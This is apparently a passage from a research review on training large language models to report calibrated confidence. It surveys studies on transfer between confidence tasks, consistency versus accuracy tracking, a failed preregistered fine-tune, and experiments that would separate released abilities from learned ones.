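The transfer from the Delegate Game is notable because the game's labels recorded only whether to answer or delegate, so the model could not have learned from them which confidence numbers to write. Delegation may also be a good way to train the confidence signal, because Ackerman found that, after controlling for surface cues, models' choices in the game were in most cases more closely related to the entropy of their answer probabilities than their stated confidence was.

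*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* looks for the same shared signal in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct without training the model to state its confidence or to delegate. It identifies directions in the hidden states associated with uncertainty while the model answers multiple-choice questions, then tests them on both tasks. It reports evidence that the model reuses these representations. This supports release more directly than a gain after fine-tuning does, because the weights did not change.

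Both papers relate confidence to the model's uncertainty about its answer, not to whether the answer is right. A model that firmly holds a misconception would do well on the Explicit Confidence Task by reporting high confidence in it. This difference between certainty and accuracy may also explain why the 8-billion-weight Llama's confidence directions aligned with its answer-certainty directions, while Miao and Ungar found almost no alignment between stated confidence and accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B.

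### Gains that do not cross between tasks

If training releases one general ability, training on one confidence task should improve performance on another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

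To set the confidence targets, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most frequent one. They then replaced each level of agreement with the accuracy observed at that level. For example, on hard exam questions, eight matching answers out of ten might give a target of only 35%. For the comparison task, the target was the question with the higher agreement.

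The table shows the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on three datasets that were not used in training.

| Test set | Before training | Trained on stated confidence | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

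Training on stated confidence carried over to new subjects but did not reliably improve comparisons, and training on comparisons did not improve stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines, not two ways to express one signal.

Alternatively, both tasks may use the same signal, but the model may need training on each one to report it. The benefit of joint training fits this explanation, though in Llama it improved only stated confidence and made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone. The Delegate Game result shows that training can transfer between tasks in at least one model, so these failures to transfer do not rule out a shared signal.

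Another experiment gives more support to the idea that training releases an ability the model already had. The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to state the raw level of agreement among its answers, without using the correct answers. Its AUROC was about the same as with the corrected targets, but its calibration error was 0.27 higher. On grade-school mathematics, this training raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.79. The correctness labels had therefore set the scale of the confidence scores but not their ranking. However, the model might have learned during training which types of question produce scattered answers.

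The model could do some of this ranking before any training. Asked which of two grade-school mathematics questions it was more likely to answer correctly, the original GPT-4.1-mini picked the right one in 75% of the pairs where it answered exactly one correctly. This is close to the AUROC of 0.76 that its stated confidence reached after training, though the comparison was somewhat easier because the researchers excluded pairs with equal agreement. On the hard exam questions, comparison scored only 0.55 before training, so a new prompt does not generally replace fine-tuning.

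### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency elsewhere

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) gives the strongest reason for caution about what training teaches. The researchers added LoRA adapters and a linear probe to each of ten open models, and trained both to predict the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions before it answered. Accuracy here means the probability the original model assigned to the correct option. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

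The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. But the first figure uses the number the model wrote, while the second uses the output of the trained probe. Yax and colleagues acknowledge this difference in measurement and explain that an untrained probe gives arbitrary outputs. A better baseline would be a probe trained on the original hidden states with the same labels. Miao and Ungar's probe on unchanged weights had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, though on different questions, so much of the rise from 0.04 might not have required an adapter.

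The study's main finding is that the trained confidence often follows the consistency of the model's answers instead of their accuracy. For a question with $M$ options, consistency is

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

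On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

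Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by a single digit, while training included harder multiplication and other easy sums. The medical test covered topics, such as ophthalmology, that were separate from those in training. To check this explanation, the researchers tested every trained model on every dataset and subtracted confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive result means confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency.

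| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

The same pattern appeared for individual questions. Trained confidence tended to be closer to consistency, relative to accuracy, on questions that were farther from their 100 nearest training questions, as measured by a text-embedding model (a correlation of 0.49). Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical datasets, it later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions.

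Consistency can be calculated from the model's output probabilities, so a probe on the last layer might simply have picked it up there. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence on the academic and medical questions still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, it now followed accuracy only slightly more closely than consistency.

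Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as a "first-person" form of metacognition, because the model reads how concentrated its own beliefs are. They compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer learning from examples which topics the model is good at. For arithmetic, the adapted network might instead have learned to calculate better from more than 100,000 labelled sums, and so to recognise the original model's mistakes, but under either explanation it learned accuracy tracking from the labels.

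The consistency result is better evidence that training releases a signal the model already had. Labels on arithmetic are unlikely to teach a model which medical questions it will answer inconsistently, so a signal that carries over from arithmetic to medicine probably comes from the model's own processing. But this signal would miss a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, which is the error a user would most want it to flag.

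### A failed test and a probe as teacher

Training can also fail when the weights contain useful information. In Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B, the model's stated confidence was at the top of the scale for 97.7% of trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on the last layer had one of 0.805.

Cacioli registered a training plan before collecting these results. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was correct. This left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%,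 which counted as a failure under the registered rules.

After seeing the fine-tune fail, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, while a model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. The trained model wrote either 5% or 95% for nearly every question. It was right on 22.3% of the questions it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%. Its overall accuracy was still only 49.7%. The result needs replication because the change was unplanned, but it shows that one unsuccessful fine-tune is poor evidence that a capability is missing.

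The rescued score is below the probe's 0.805 on the original weights, which is compatible with training having released information those weights already held. The shuffled control shows that the model learned more than a new format for its ratings, but not whether the real targets taught it to consult its own state or to recognise difficult questions.

Computing Cacioli's targets requires an answer key, because they count how many of the model's samples are correct. Cacioli nonetheless describes them as coming from the model's own samples and not from an external source of correctness. The same count, used as a confidence signal, had an AUROC of 0.999, and Cacioli calls the drop to 0.774 a compression loss of about 22.5%. That comparison is misleading because a user without the answers could not compute the count.

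*Making LLMs Say What They Know*, a 2026 paper that shares a code repository with Cacioli's study, uses a LoRA adapter to train a model to state confidence that matches the output of a probe reading its hidden states. In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, the stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion weights, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, measured from the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written number.

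The trained signal also worked on two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. Patching, which copies hidden states between runs, worked at the position where the model writes its confidence (91% in one direction and 89% in the other) but performed at chance in the middle of the question. Patching left 83% of the answers unchanged. The paper interprets these results as support for a routing problem, in which the information exists but does not reach the written confidence.

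If a probe works on the original states, the information was decodable before the adapter existed. But the probe may have learned from its labels to recognise hard topics, and the adapter would then pass this shortcut on, as KAPPA can. The adapter may also do more than copy the probe, since the trained model's confidence-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.862 on grade-school mathematics, higher than the probe's.

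### Experiments that would separate release from learning

The two explanations predict different results in several experiments.

| Experiment | Expected if training releases an ability | Expected if training teaches one |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the trained model with the best prompts, token probabilities and probes on the original weights | The original weights already give most of the ranking | The trained model ranks answers much better |
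| Train a model on another model's correctness labels | It learns to predict its own results faster and better | It learns to predict both about equally well |
| Test on distant subjects and in a new response format, alongside a classifier given only the question | The model's gain transfers and the classifier's does not | The gain fades, or the classifier transfers equally well |
| Change what the model knows after its confidence training | Confidence follows the new knowledge without new labels | Confidence reflects the old pattern of successes |

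**Frozen-weight baselines** are the easiest of these tests to run, and they sometimes do well. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that token probabilities, which need no training, carried over between datasets where supervised predictors failed. If the baseline includes a probe, the probe should be trained on the same labels as the fine-tuned model and compared with a classifier given only the question.

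**Training on another model's labels** tests for private information more directly. Kadavath and colleagues did this with two models, but only one had a clear advantage in predicting its own results. A stronger test would score the trained models only on questions where the two models' results differ, as Ashuach and colleagues did with probes.

Transfer tests should include confident errors as a separate group. If a model trained to report its confidence on arithmetic also reports low confidence in its inconsistent medical answers, but not in its consistently wrong ones, then training has released information about consistency rather than a general ability to detect errors.

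Changing what the model knows would break the link between a question's wording and its difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues came close when they added a relevant article to the prompt and the model's predicted chance of success rose. A stricter test would take a model already trained to report its confidence and teach it the answers to only half of a set of obscure questions, without confidence labels. If its confidence rose only for the facts it had learned, it could not be relying on topic or wording alone.
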